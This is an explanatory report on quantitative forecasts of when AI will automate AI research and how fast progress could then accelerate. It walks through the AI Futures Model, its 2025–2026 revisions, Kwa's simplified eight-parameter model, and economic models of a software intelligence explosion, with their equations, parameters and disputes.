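A company that runs experiments faster can still choose the wrong ones. The model therefore multiplies throughput by taste, and software efficiency, S, grows according to

research effort = taste × experiment throughput

growth rate of S = research effort × S^(−β)

β plays the same role here as φ in the earlier formula, but their values aren't directly comparable because the models use different measures of research effort.

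Taste measures how much value a researcher gets from each experiment. The model gives the median human researcher a taste of 1 and someone at the 99.9th percentile a taste of 3.7. The 99.9th percentile is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. AI taste is measured on the same scale and rises by a fixed number of standard deviations with each tenfold increase in effective compute.

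In the model, AI replaces any researcher whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average across everyone who chooses experiments. Early gains are therefore small. An AI as good as the median researcher, replacing everyone below the median, raises the average by only 12%. An AI as good as a researcher at the 99.9th percentile multiplies it by 3.4 if everyone relies on it. Together with the 4.5-fold gain in throughput from the table, this would make research effort about 15 times higher.

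The time from an Automated Coder to a Superhuman AI Researcher depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste is when coding is automated, and how quickly that taste improves. Kokotajlo checked the starting level of taste against his intuition. On his December settings, AI matches the taste of a median company researcher around May 2030, when it makes coding about ten times faster, and he found that plausible. If AI coders arrived with much worse taste, the company would run many more experiments, but people would still have to choose them.

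The average probably understates the value of the best people, who set directions for everyone else. Extending the scale far beyond humans is also speculative. A survey with 12 responses found that an extra standard deviation was worth about as much near the top of the human range as in the middle. This supports using the formula for people, but not for AI far above them. The model slows the growth of taste as it nears an assumed limit.

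The AI Futures Model bases its estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves on how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other measures. Taste is hard to measure directly because few people agree in advance on which ideas are good. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* presents a benchmark in which models predict which approaches will pay off before anyone tries them. The benchmark ranks papers by how quickly they collect citations, which is at best a rough proxy for taste because citations also reflect fashion and authors' fame.

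### The taste-only singularity

Once AI can do all the coding and is better than anyone at choosing experiments (a skill called research taste), human researchers no longer affect the pace of progress. Better software improves AI's taste, which speeds up the search for better software, but each improvement also makes the next one harder to find. A *taste-only singularity* happens if this loop accelerates without further gains from coding or more compute.

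Let m be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. With chips and coding held fixed, effective compute rises in proportion to S, so taste rises as S^m and the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m − β). Growth accelerates if m is larger than β, so the outcome depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. The time for each doubling of taste, divided by the time for the previous one, is

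b = 2^(β/m − 1)

Lifland's December medians are 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, which give a b of 1.2. Each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so there is no singularity. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take 45 months. With b at 0.7, roughly the value used in the AI 2027 takeoff model, five doublings take 17 months, and infinitely many would take 20 months if nothing set a limit.

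Small changes in m or β can move b across the threshold. In 38% of simulations with Lifland's settings, successive doublings get faster, and in 17% they accelerate at least as much as in the AI 2027 model. The median is slower mainly because AI's taste improves less quickly in the AI Futures Model. Davidson and Houlden assess the same kind of explosion using the returns to software research as a whole, without separating out taste.

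If the best researcher in a company is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, a Superintelligent AI Researcher is 9.3 above it and has a taste of about 50. Raising taste from 3.7 to that level takes nearly four doublings. With m at 0.248, this requires about 15 doublings of effective compute, or 4.6 orders of magnitude, and the limits on taste would increase that requirement.

Slower doublings don't rule out superintelligence, because the company keeps acquiring chips and coding still contributes a little. With Lifland's settings, the median simulation takes about five years to get from an Automated Coder to superintelligence. Some simulations go from a Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence in months. In others the explosion fizzles out, and further progress has to wait for more compute.

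### The December 2025 forecasts

Lifland ran the model with his own settings and then adjusted the results for considerations it leaves out.

| | Model output | Lifland's adjusted view |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder, median | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Automated Coder, 90th percentile | 2062 | 2085 |
| Automated Coder to superintelligence within one year | 26% | 30% |
| Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years | 43% | 60% |

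He forecast a later date for the Automated Coder than the model gave, mainly because the model might contain undiscovered mistakes. He had done the same with the AI 2027 model, choosing a median of 2030 for a superhuman coder when a version of that model gave December 2028, and he later thought his date looked better. He also expected shortages of training data to cause some delay, whereas the model assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms.

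His reasons for a faster takeoff concern what happens after coding is automated. The model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips and with the wider economy. Both have long lead times, but they could matter within a year and would matter more over three years. A company with vast amounts of AI labour could also shift towards research that needs less compute, which would weaken the bottleneck in the throughput formula.

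Kokotajlo kept the model's median of late 2029 for an Automated Coder, based on his settings, but widened the range around it. He put a 9% chance on AI progress going "crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance on there still being no artificial general intelligence in 2050. His intuition favoured earlier dates because coding agents had improved so much in a year and he had seen AI overcome many supposed limits of current methods. He took more seriously AI's difficulty in learning continually on the job and its need for far more data than people, but he thought AI might automate most AI research without overcoming either limit. He also had private information that pointed to shorter timelines.

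For takeoff, Kokotajlo moved some probability from slow outcomes to fast ones, as Lifland had. He trusted this part of the model less than its timelines. In the simulations, early automation tends to go with a fast takeoff, partly because the model links how fast coding improves to how fast taste improves. Kokotajlo wasn't sure this is right, since companies will have accumulated far more chips if an Automated Coder arrives late, and takeoff could then be extremely fast.

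The AI Futures Model gives later dates than its predecessor, the AI 2027 model. With Lifland's median parameters and superexponential horizons, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Its developers attribute about two of those five years to AI's smaller effect on research before that milestone, and about one year each to new parameter estimates, slower projected growth in compute and staff, and the inclusion of experiment compute. Most of the change therefore came from rethinking the model, and a smaller part from new evidence about AI.

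Several newspapers then reported the default dates on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, although they came from Lifland's settings. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* describes the mix-up, and the default was changed to Kokotajlo's settings.

### The 2026 revisions

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published on 2 April, moved the forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032, which was slightly earlier than his first December figure, to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier.

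METR had enlarged its task suite and tested new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and time horizons were still growing at the faster rate seen since 2024. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. Other signs of progress were the rapid growth in revenue from Anthropic's coding agent and the success of AI 2027's early predictions, though events were moving more slowly than in the scenario.

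To explain why he and Kokotajlo still disagreed, Lifland tested their settings one at a time and reported the results on the AI Futures Project's blog. Raising Kokotajlo's doubling time to 4.5 months moved his modelled date from June to October 2028. Then raising his required horizon from one year to Lifland's 125 years moved it to December 2029, almost the same date as Lifland's settings give. The longer horizon added only 14 months, rather than the 31 it would add at a constant doubling time, because horizons in the model grow superexponentially.

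Lifland thought he and Kokotajlo disagreed about the horizon because he expected an Automated Coder to need higher reliability and to handle longer tasks. They also measured the length of a task differently when many people would work on it in parallel. For takeoff, they differed mainly on how fast AI's research taste improves, which Kokotajlo set at 3.0 and Lifland at 2.1. Using Lifland's value lengthened Kokotajlo's takeoff from 1 year to 1.75 years.

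In August, the AI Futures Project followed with *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which introduced two alternatives to time horizon for setting the requirement. The authors prefer *coding uplift*, or how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially, since an uplift of exactly one means AI makes no difference. The simple version of this method is

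months to an Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo's medians are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The first row below uses these values and counts from August 2026. Each of the other rows changes one value.

| Current uplift | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | Spring 2028 |
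| 2 | 5 months | 32 | Autumn 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | Late 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | Autumn 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | Spring 2030 |

The required uplift now matters little, since using the full model's median of 32 adds less than four months to the simple forecast. But the current uplift matters a great deal, and nobody has measured it well. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. METR thought those figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4. The estimate of how fast uplift grows is also weak, because it compares that average with a median of 1.25 from an earlier survey of 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding agent.

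One reader questioned whether uplift can show when a company could do without programmers. If even one task still requires people, AI working alone produces nothing, however much it speeds people up. The model avoids this problem by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, which may well be right, though a trend in uplift can't establish it.

The other new method uses the leading AI developer's revenue, which has risen tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The method extends this relationship to a guess at the revenue that would go with an Automated Coder. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the method assumes growth will slow and uses a current rate of five to seven times a year. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers.

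All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement means less than it seems to, because the same people chose the parameters for each method. They admit that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he chose his uplift settings. Kokotajlo found further support in a comparison with AI 2027. If events continue at 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

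The August update also slowed the predicted takeoff somewhat. In earlier versions, AI benefited from a better algorithm immediately, but in practice a company first has to train a new model with it. Adding this delay made very fast takeoffs less likely.

The taste settings moved in the other direction after the forecasters saw unpublished work by P-Zero Research, a new evaluation organisation. In its preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. Lifland raised his estimate of the speed of taste improvement from 2.1 to 2.3 and of the best researchers' taste from 3.7 to 4. With his other December settings unchanged, m would rise from 0.248 to about 0.29, still below a β of 0.315. With the same β, m would be about 0.38 under Kokotajlo's values and about 0.36 under those of Brendan Halstead, who published his own settings for the first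 time. At their median settings, the model would produce a taste-only singularity for Kokotajlo and Halstead but not for Lifland.

Halstead thought the model was too confident about when the Automated Coder would arrive. With his settings, it gave a 70% chance of arrival by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which he reduced to 60% and 80%. For takeoff, he shortened many of the slowest simulations to account for automated chip production. He also set a minimum takeoff length of six months in a quarter of the simulations, in case research has bottlenecks that aren't in the equations.

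Overall, the forecasts moved only slightly earlier in August. A reader noted that Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was less than two and a half years away, or before early 2029. The authors now make all their dates conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible, so a government-imposed slowdown would delay the real dates without showing that the model was wrong. The same reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts were no closer together even though the milestones were getting nearer, and the authors agreed that this was concerning.

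## How does an eight-parameter model work, and what does it drop?

Kwa's model reduces AI research to two equations, one for the speed of software progress and one for the share of AI research that AI can do. Kwa started from the AI Futures Model, removed time horizons and research taste, and spent about 15 hours building and writing up the result. His note for METR (2026) puts 99% automation of AI research in 2032, close to Lifland's forecast at the time for an Automated Coder.

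### The two equations

Suppose a company has L researchers and AI can do a share f of their tasks. The researchers then work only on the tasks AI can't do, so their labour on each of those tasks rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f). Kwa assumes AI does the other tasks so fast that nobody waits for it. If f is 37.5%, 100 researchers get as much done as 160 would without AI, as Amdahl's law implies.

Research also needs compute, C. Kwa combines it with labour in a Cobb-Douglas function to get research output, R:

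R = [L/(1 − f)]^α × C^ζ

The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute each contribute. Research then improves the efficiency of software, S:

S' = R × S^(1 − β)

S' is the amount by which S rises per year. Dividing both sides by S gives a growth rate of R × S^(−β), which is the semi-endogenous law again, with β measuring how much harder each further gain becomes. Substituting for R gives Kwa's first equation:

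S' = [L/(1 − f)]^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

The second equation says how much research AI can do at a given level of effective compute, C × S:

f = σ(v × [log(C × S) − log E_hac])

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1. The logarithms are natural ones. E_hac is the effective compute at which AI can do half of AI research, and v, the automation velocity, measures how quickly f responds to better AI. The same equation is easier to use in this form:

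f/(1 − f) = (C × S / E_hac)^v

The left side is the ratio of automated to unautomated work, which is 1 when AI does half the work and 99 when AI does 99% of it.

Kwa chose a logistic curve because it is the simplest function that keeps a share between 0 and 1, and because he expects that once AI does more than half of the research, each equal step in capability will automate the same fraction of the remaining work. That expectation is an intuition about work that nobody has automated yet, and much of the forecast depends on it.

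Eight assumptions supply the numbers. Kwa calls them educated guesses, which he drew from other models and from asking around.

| Assumption | Range or path | Middle of range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of S in January 2026 | 5 times a year | |
| f in January 2026 | 25% to 50% | 37.5% |
| 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 | 2.85 |
| Labour's share, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 | 0.235 |
| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 | 0.9 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 | 0.65 |
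| Staff, L | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year | |
| Compute, C | Grows 2.6 times a year until 2029, then more slowly, from 2 times a year in 2030 to 1.25 times in 2058 | |

The middle values imply an α of about 0.21 and a ζ of about 0.69. At that α, automating 37.5% of the work increases labour 1.6-fold but adds only about 10% to research output.

The least familiar number is 1/v. To raise automation from 50% to 73%, effective compute must grow by a factor of e^(1/v), which is 4.5 at the low end of Kwa's range for 1/v and 67 at the high end. Another researcher, David Rein, would raise the low end of 1/v to 2.1, which would rule out the fastest automation in Kwa's range.

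### From 37.5% to 99%

At 37.5% automation, the ratio of automated to unautomated work is 0.6. At 99% it is 99, or 165 times higher. With 1/v at 2.85, the effective compute needed to get there is

2.85 × log₁₀(165) = 6.3 orders of magnitude

In January 2026, software efficiency was growing by a factor of 5 a year and compute by a factor of 2.6, so effective compute was growing by a factor of 13, or 1.1 orders of magnitude (OOMs), a year. At that pace, effective compute would grow by 6.3 OOMs in 5.7 years, and automation would reach 99% in September 2031.

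Reaching 90% automation takes 3.4 OOMs, and going from 90% to 99% takes another 3.0. In GATE, by contrast, each OOM adds the same number of percentage points until automation is complete.

The distance to 99% automation of research depends more on 1/v than on the starting share. It would be 5.7 OOMs if AI already did half of the research in January 2026, and 7.0 OOMs if it did a quarter. With the starting share held at 37.5%, the distance goes from 3.3 to 9.3 OOMs as 1/v moves across its range.

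### Why the pace changes

Growth in effective compute slows from 13 times a year, because software gains get harder while the inputs to research grow. With the middle values, and with staff and compute growing fast until the end of 2029, the two equations give 99% automation in about August 2032. If that growth slows from the beginning of 2029 instead, the date moves to early 2033. Both dates are about a year later than the constant rate would give.

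The table shows what has changed between January 2026 and August 2032 in the first of these runs.

| | Change | Effect on the growth rate of software |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 270 times more | Multiplies it by 47 |
| Staff | 20 times more | Multiplies it by 1.9 |
| Automation | From 37.5% to 99% | Multiplies it by 2.4 |
| Software efficiency | 7,800 times higher | Divides it by 340 |

Research output rises about 210-fold, but it would have to rise 340-fold to keep software efficiency growing at its original rate. Software efficiency therefore grows by a factor of 2.8 per year by the end, down from a factor of 5 at the start.

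Until 2030 the opposing effects nearly cancel. Software growth drops to about 4.2 times a year by 2028, then rises slightly to 4.4 times by 2030 as automation spreads. After that, the company can't add chips and staff as quickly, and the growth rate falls.

Kwa's model includes the feedback loop, but most of the progress it predicts comes from growth in the number of chips rather than from automation. Automating 99% of the research makes people's labour 100 times more productive than it would be with no AI, but labour has an exponent of 0.21, so the gain is only about 2.6-fold. Compute has an exponent of 0.69, and the assumed supply of chips grows 270-fold.

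### What the simulations give

Kwa samples the uncertain parameters independently. Most of the 40 simulated paths he plots reach 99% automation by the early to mid 2030s. He gives the median as "late 2032" in his summary and "mid-2032" in his list of observations. He doesn't put much weight on either date, because he hasn't thought hard about the parameter values.

By 2035, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher than in January 2026. In the run with middle values, it is about 850 times higher at the start of 2035. Most of the extra research only offsets the growing difficulty of finding improvements, so software doesn't improve hundreds of times faster. Software efficiency is at least 1,000 times higher by the end, and the top of its range is 10 million times in one part of the note and 100 million in another.

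Kwa concludes that existing trends would produce extremely powerful AI in the 2030s even if AI never fully automates coding or develops superhuman research taste. This conclusion depends on the trends continuing, and he can't test the model against the past because AI did so little AI research before 2025.

### What Kwa removed or changed

| AI Futures Model | Kwa's model | Effect of the change on the date |
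|---|---|---|
| AI eventually does every coding task | AI approaches 100% of AI research but never reaches it | Later |
| Extra work on some tasks makes up slightly for a shortage on others (ρ = −2) | No substitution between tasks | Later |
| Research taste multiplies the value of experiments | No separate research taste | Later |
| AI is only somewhat faster than people at a newly automated task | AI is so fast that it never holds up the work | Sooner |
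| Scarce compute limits what extra labour can add (ρ = −0.15) | Cobb-Douglas, with no such limit | Sooner |
| Time horizons set the requirement for an Automated Coder | The current automated share and its rate of increase set the date | Depends on how horizons grow |

Kwa describes the first two changes as deliberately conservative. In the AI Futures Model, the curve for automated coding levels off at 105% by default, a number he finds somewhat arbitrary, so AI passes 100% at some finite level of effective compute. Kwa's model stays below 100%, which rules out full automation, an outcome other forecasters take seriously. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from about 15% earlier.

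Ruling out substitution matters less. At 90% automation, labour input in Kwa's model is 10 times what it would be without AI. With a ρ of −2 and unlimited AI, it would be 32 times. Raising these to the power of 0.21 reduces them to factors of 1.6 and 2.1.

Kwa's model also leaves out research taste, which has a larger effect. In the AI Futures Model, AI with the taste of a top researcher can more than triple the value of every experiment. Kwa sees the early stages of taste as an extension of the planning that coding already requires, so his f includes some of it. He ignores the later stages, in which AI becomes much better than people at choosing what to try.

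Kwa writes that using Cobb-Douglas is the only difference that makes the date earlier. But the assumption that AI is never a bottleneck should also make it earlier, because the AI Futures Model limits AI's speed at each newly automated task and makes it share a limited stock of chips.

Lifland avoided Cobb-Douglas because it implies that unlimited labour would produce unlimited progress even on a fixed number of chips. Kwa doesn't find this so implausible, since an infinite workforce could do the arithmetic of a training run by hand. He also argues, more practically, that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold during the period in question, too little for the choice of function to matter much. Lifland accepted Cobb-Douglas as a reasonable approximation in Kwa's model, where people always have some work left, but not in his own, where coding labour becomes effectively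 unlimited once AI can do every coding task.

A reader tested the point by replacing the Cobb-Douglas function with a CES function in which the scarcer input is a bottleneck. To the reader's surprise, this delayed 99% automation by only about two years. Many economists expect bottlenecks to matter more. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, study automation in the US economy task by task and argue that bottlenecks restrain explosive growth. Kwa replied that the disagreement depends on whether AI research is much easier to automate than the rest of the economy. His view is plausible because a company can run AI research almost entirely on computers, but it would still have to wait for experiments.

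The effect of leaving out time horizons is harder to classify, because Kwa's date for 99% automation falls within the range of 2028 to 2049 that different horizon curves give for an Automated Coder. The first version of his note, which METR published on 10 February 2026, counted the absence of superexponential horizons as a third conservative assumption. The corrected version, on METR's other site, removes it from the list and explains that capability in the model happens to grow more slowly than exponentially because of the missing research taste and the chosen parameter values.

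### Why the model stops short of takeoff

Kwa says his model forecasts timelines, not takeoff, by which he means the period from a Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence and beyond. His equations leave out the feedback from research taste that can drive takeoff in the AI Futures Model. He warns that if superhuman taste makes AI development orders of magnitude more efficient, takeoff could be faster than his model predicts.

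The parameter ranges also prevent software progress from sustaining itself. When f is close to 1, the factor 1/(1 − f) rises roughly as S^v, so automation raises research output as S^(αv). With staff and chips held fixed, the growth rate of software is then proportional to

S^(αv − β)

Growth accelerates only if αv is larger than β. The largest αv that Kwa's ranges allow is 0.35/1.5, or 0.23, and the smallest β is 0.3. So in every draw from these ranges, each software improvement makes the next one slower unless the company keeps adding chips or people. Readers can't use this model to learn whether an intelligence explosion is possible, because Kwa's choice of ranges already rules one out.

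With the middle values, the equations imply that the earlier takeoff Davidson studies lasts about seven and a half years, compared with a median of 4.3 years from 20% to 100% in the Full Takeoff Model. AI's share of AI research passed 20% around January 2025, if effective compute was already growing 13-fold a year, and it reaches 99% in August 2032. The takeoff is longer mainly because 20% and 99% are 7.4 OOMs apart on Kwa's curve, while Davidson's best guess for the whole economy was 4 OOMs.

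### Superhuman AI researchers before 2036?

After trying variations on the AI Futures Model, Kwa came to think that "any reasonable timelines model" would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. This goes further than his own results, because his model predicts when 99% of research tasks will be automated, with people still doing the last 1%. An AI that can do 99% of the tasks might lack the judgement that makes the best researchers valuable, which his model leaves out. To get from 99% automation to superhuman researchers, he has to assume that the remaining abilities arrive within about three years.

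The larger models' central forecasts mostly support him. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), GATE's median parameters give artificial general intelligence in 2034, and the Full Takeoff Model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s when its inputs reflect the faster growth of compute and algorithms since 2023. Lifland's and Kokotajlo's medians for an Automated Coder were also well before 2036, and both have since moved earlier.

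These models don't provide independent evidence, however, because they all measure capability in effective compute and assume that enough of it will automate AI research. A reasonable model could allow that some necessary ability might not come with more effective compute, and could give a much later date.

The AI Futures Model also contains a counterexample, in the setting that Kwa criticises. If time horizons grow exponentially and never faster, Lifland's other settings put the Automated Coder around 2049, and a Superhuman AI Researcher would come later. Kwa thinks such a late date doesn't fit what people already know about AI's usefulness. But plain exponential growth is the simplest reading of METR's data, so it is hard to call a model unreasonable for using it.

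The forecast also makes a broad exception for a wall, by which Kwa means that growth in compute and staff slows around 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and companies run out of new ways to turn resources into performance. He thinks this combination is unlikely because companies have already found several things to scale up, including pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute a model uses to answer a question, and one or two more might be enough. But his baseline already assumes that compute and staff grow much more slowly after 2029, so the exception mainly excludes the possibility that new ideas fail.

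Slower growth in compute could delay AI progress more than it does in his equations. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that exponential growth in compute has driven the trend in time horizons. Using OpenAI's own projection of its compute, it finds that a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would come seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests. Although that projection reflects a company's published plans and not a hard limit on compute, a delay of that size could push many forecasts past 2036.

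Kwa could answer that chips alone will eventually be enough. The reader who tested the CES function also switched off software progress, and the model still reached 99% automation by 2045. This shows how much the result depends on the assumed growth in chips and on the logistic curve. Without progress in algorithms, though, Kwa's model misses 2036 by almost a decade.

The claim fairly describes where most compute-centric models put their medians in 2026, but it is too strong as a claim about any reasonable model.

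### Lifland's objection

Lifland welcomed the simpler model but told Kwa that its forecast of 99% automation before 2040 seemed "implausibly confident". In December 2025, he gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of none before 2085. As the AI Futures Project explained to a reader, part of that long tail arises because growth in compute and staff slows over time, so the same uncertainty about the requirement covers many more years.

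Kwa's parameter ranges also allow late dates, but his simulations rarely produce them. If β is 1, 1/v is 4.2 and AI did only a quarter of AI research in January 2026, the equations don't reach 99% automation until about 2044. All three values are within his ranges, but they almost never occur together because he draws each one independently from a distribution that makes the ends of its range unlikely. In his tests, neither slow automation nor steeply diminishing returns alone moved the median much past 2036. The simulations also don't vary the starting growth of software, the supply of chips or the shape of the automation curve, all of which forecasters disagree about.

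Kwa conceded that his overall view was more uncertain than the model and that he had no well-considered probabilities. He still defended narrower ranges, arguing that rough estimates of *uplift* are already evidence against very late dates. If AI did at most 20% of AI research at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, the ratio of automated to unautomated work rose from 0.25 to 0.6, or 2.4-fold, in one year. At that pace, it would reach 19, or 95% automation, in about four more years. Kwa calculated that this would correspond to a time horizon of about 14 years in the AI Futures Model, far below the 125 years Lifland thought an Automated Coder would need, and should give a date before about 2045 even without superexponential growth.

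Kwa had derived the 37.5% from an uplift of 1.6 on the AI Futures Project's website. Lifland told him that the uplift figure was out of date and should have been 1.8, which corresponds to 44%. With this change, the ratio more than triples in a year, and 95% automation is less than three years away instead of four. The correction strengthens Kwa's case, but it also supports Lifland's complaint that forecasters know too little about current uplift, or the trend it follows, to draw precise conclusions from it.

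Another reader objected that precise models tend to make people overconfident, so modellers should err towards wide ranges. Kwa didn't think a modeller should widen a range just to match a vaguer overall opinion, because a mismatch between the two more likely points to factors outside the model. The modeller then has to decide whether those factors are worth including. This is a sound rule for building models, but anyone who uses the 2032 date has to add the missing uncertainty themselves.

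Kwa attributes most of that uncertainty to whether the logistic curve holds, which would mean that the later parts of AI research are about as easy to automate as the early parts were. Lifland doubted that a logistic curve was the right shape. After talking in person, they agreed that direct measurements of uplift could plausibly be a better basis for forecasts than time horizons by the end of 2026, though they may not have agreed on how likely that was.

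## Can a few equations say whether progress speeds up once AI research is automated?

Kwa's parameter ranges exclude self-sustaining software progress, while in the AI Futures Model, whether progress sustains itself depends mainly on research taste. Models of a *software intelligence explosion* address only this question. They assume that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and calculate whether each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the one before.

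In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that this doesn't follow, because good ideas may get harder to find more quickly than the machines get better at finding them.

### When each doubling is shorter than the last

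*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the two cases with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months for the first and four researchers need 4.5 months for the second, so progress slows down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and if the pattern continues, all later doublings happen within eight months of the start. Whether progress slows down depends on whether each doubling takes more than twice as much work as the one before.

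The semi-endogenous law gives the same comparison. Without its constant, and with β as in Kwa's model, it is

S' = R^λ × S^(1 − β)

As before, S' is the yearly rise in software efficiency and R is research effort. When AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to S. Replacing R with S gives

S' = S^(1 + λ − β)

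The growth rate is therefore S^(λ − β), which rises as software improves if λ is larger than β. Modellers usually combine the two parameters as r = λ/β, so progress accelerates when r is above 1. Each doubling of S takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last.

The table keeps λ at 0.6 and varies β. It gives times as multiples of the first doubling.

| β | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | First ten doublings | Endless doublings |
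|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 111% | 16.7 | Never completed |
| 0.6 | 1 | 100% | 10 | Never completed |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 93% | 7.5 | 14.9 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 81% | 4.7 | 5.3 |

With β at 0.5, infinitely many doublings would in theory take only about 15 times as long as the first one, and the first ten would take half of that time. With β at 0.75, software never stops improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

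The parameter r doesn't capture how sharply progress accelerates or how fast it is at the start. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, r is still 1.2, but the endless series of doublings takes 29 times as long as the first doubling instead of 15. If the first doubling takes six months instead of one, every later doubling also takes six times as long. Progress could therefore be fairly ordinary for several years even if r is above 1, or very fast for a year even if r is below 1.

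Eth and Davidson give an example of the latter. They think software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and that full automation might cut this to a month or two because the computing power used to train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and soon millions. The initial workforce would be much smaller if the first fully capable systems needed thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of human thought, as they might. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software is then about 30 times more efficient after ten months, even though progress has been slowing throughout. If r is 3, the four doublings after the first take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Both calculations set λ to 1, which means that researchers never duplicate each other's work.

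### Estimating r from human research

Nobody has to wait for full automation to estimate r. If software has been improving at a steady rate, the growth in research effort must have been just enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. That means

r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort

r is also the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Davidson's estimate of 1.25 in the Full Takeoff Model was therefore already an estimate of r, and it was above 1.

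Eth and Davidson rely mostly on Epoch AI's comparisons of efficiency gains with growth in the number of researchers.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method for allocating limited resources | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, by the amount of data needed | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to advanced AI, and its r is plausibly between 0.8 and 2.4. Epoch AI's preliminary work suggested that r was at least as high for language models. These figures cover only efficiency, so they miss improvements that let AI do things it couldn't do before. Eth and Davidson's best guess is that r is between 1 and 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because past researchers had more computing power each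 year.

A range with 1 in the middle can't show whether progress would speed up. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and also got ranges that extend above and below 1. They warn that the data on both research effort and results are very imperfect. A count of researchers, for instance, gives a doctoral student and a leading scientist equal weight. If the average researcher became more productive over the period, research effort grew faster than the count did, and the true r is lower than the estimate.

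### How fast and how far?

The formula for r above 1 predicts infinitely efficient software at a fixed date, which is impossible because even a perfect algorithm needs some operations to do a task. As software approaches that minimum, further gains must get harder to find, so r must eventually fall below 1. That could happen after a small improvement in efficiency or an enormous one.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, add this limit to the equation and simulate what follows. They start from AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking 30 times faster. Compute stays fixed, research labour grows in proportion to software, and the returns to research worsen as software nears its limit. Three uncertain inputs drive the results:

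| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| How much faster software progress becomes at full automation | 2 to 32 times |
| r at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| How much more efficient software can become | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude |

The middle values are 8 for the initial speed-up and 1.2 for r. So a workforce with 900 times as much thinking capacity would make progress only about eight times faster, because much of its work would be duplicated or have to wait for experiments.

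Davidson and Houlden measure the result in years of AI progress at the recent pace, counting gains from both chips and software. They estimate about a 60% chance that software alone delivers more than three years of progress within one year, and about a 20% chance that it delivers more than ten. This forecast is less dramatic than the word "explosion" suggests, though the speedup would come just as AI was overtaking the best human scientists.

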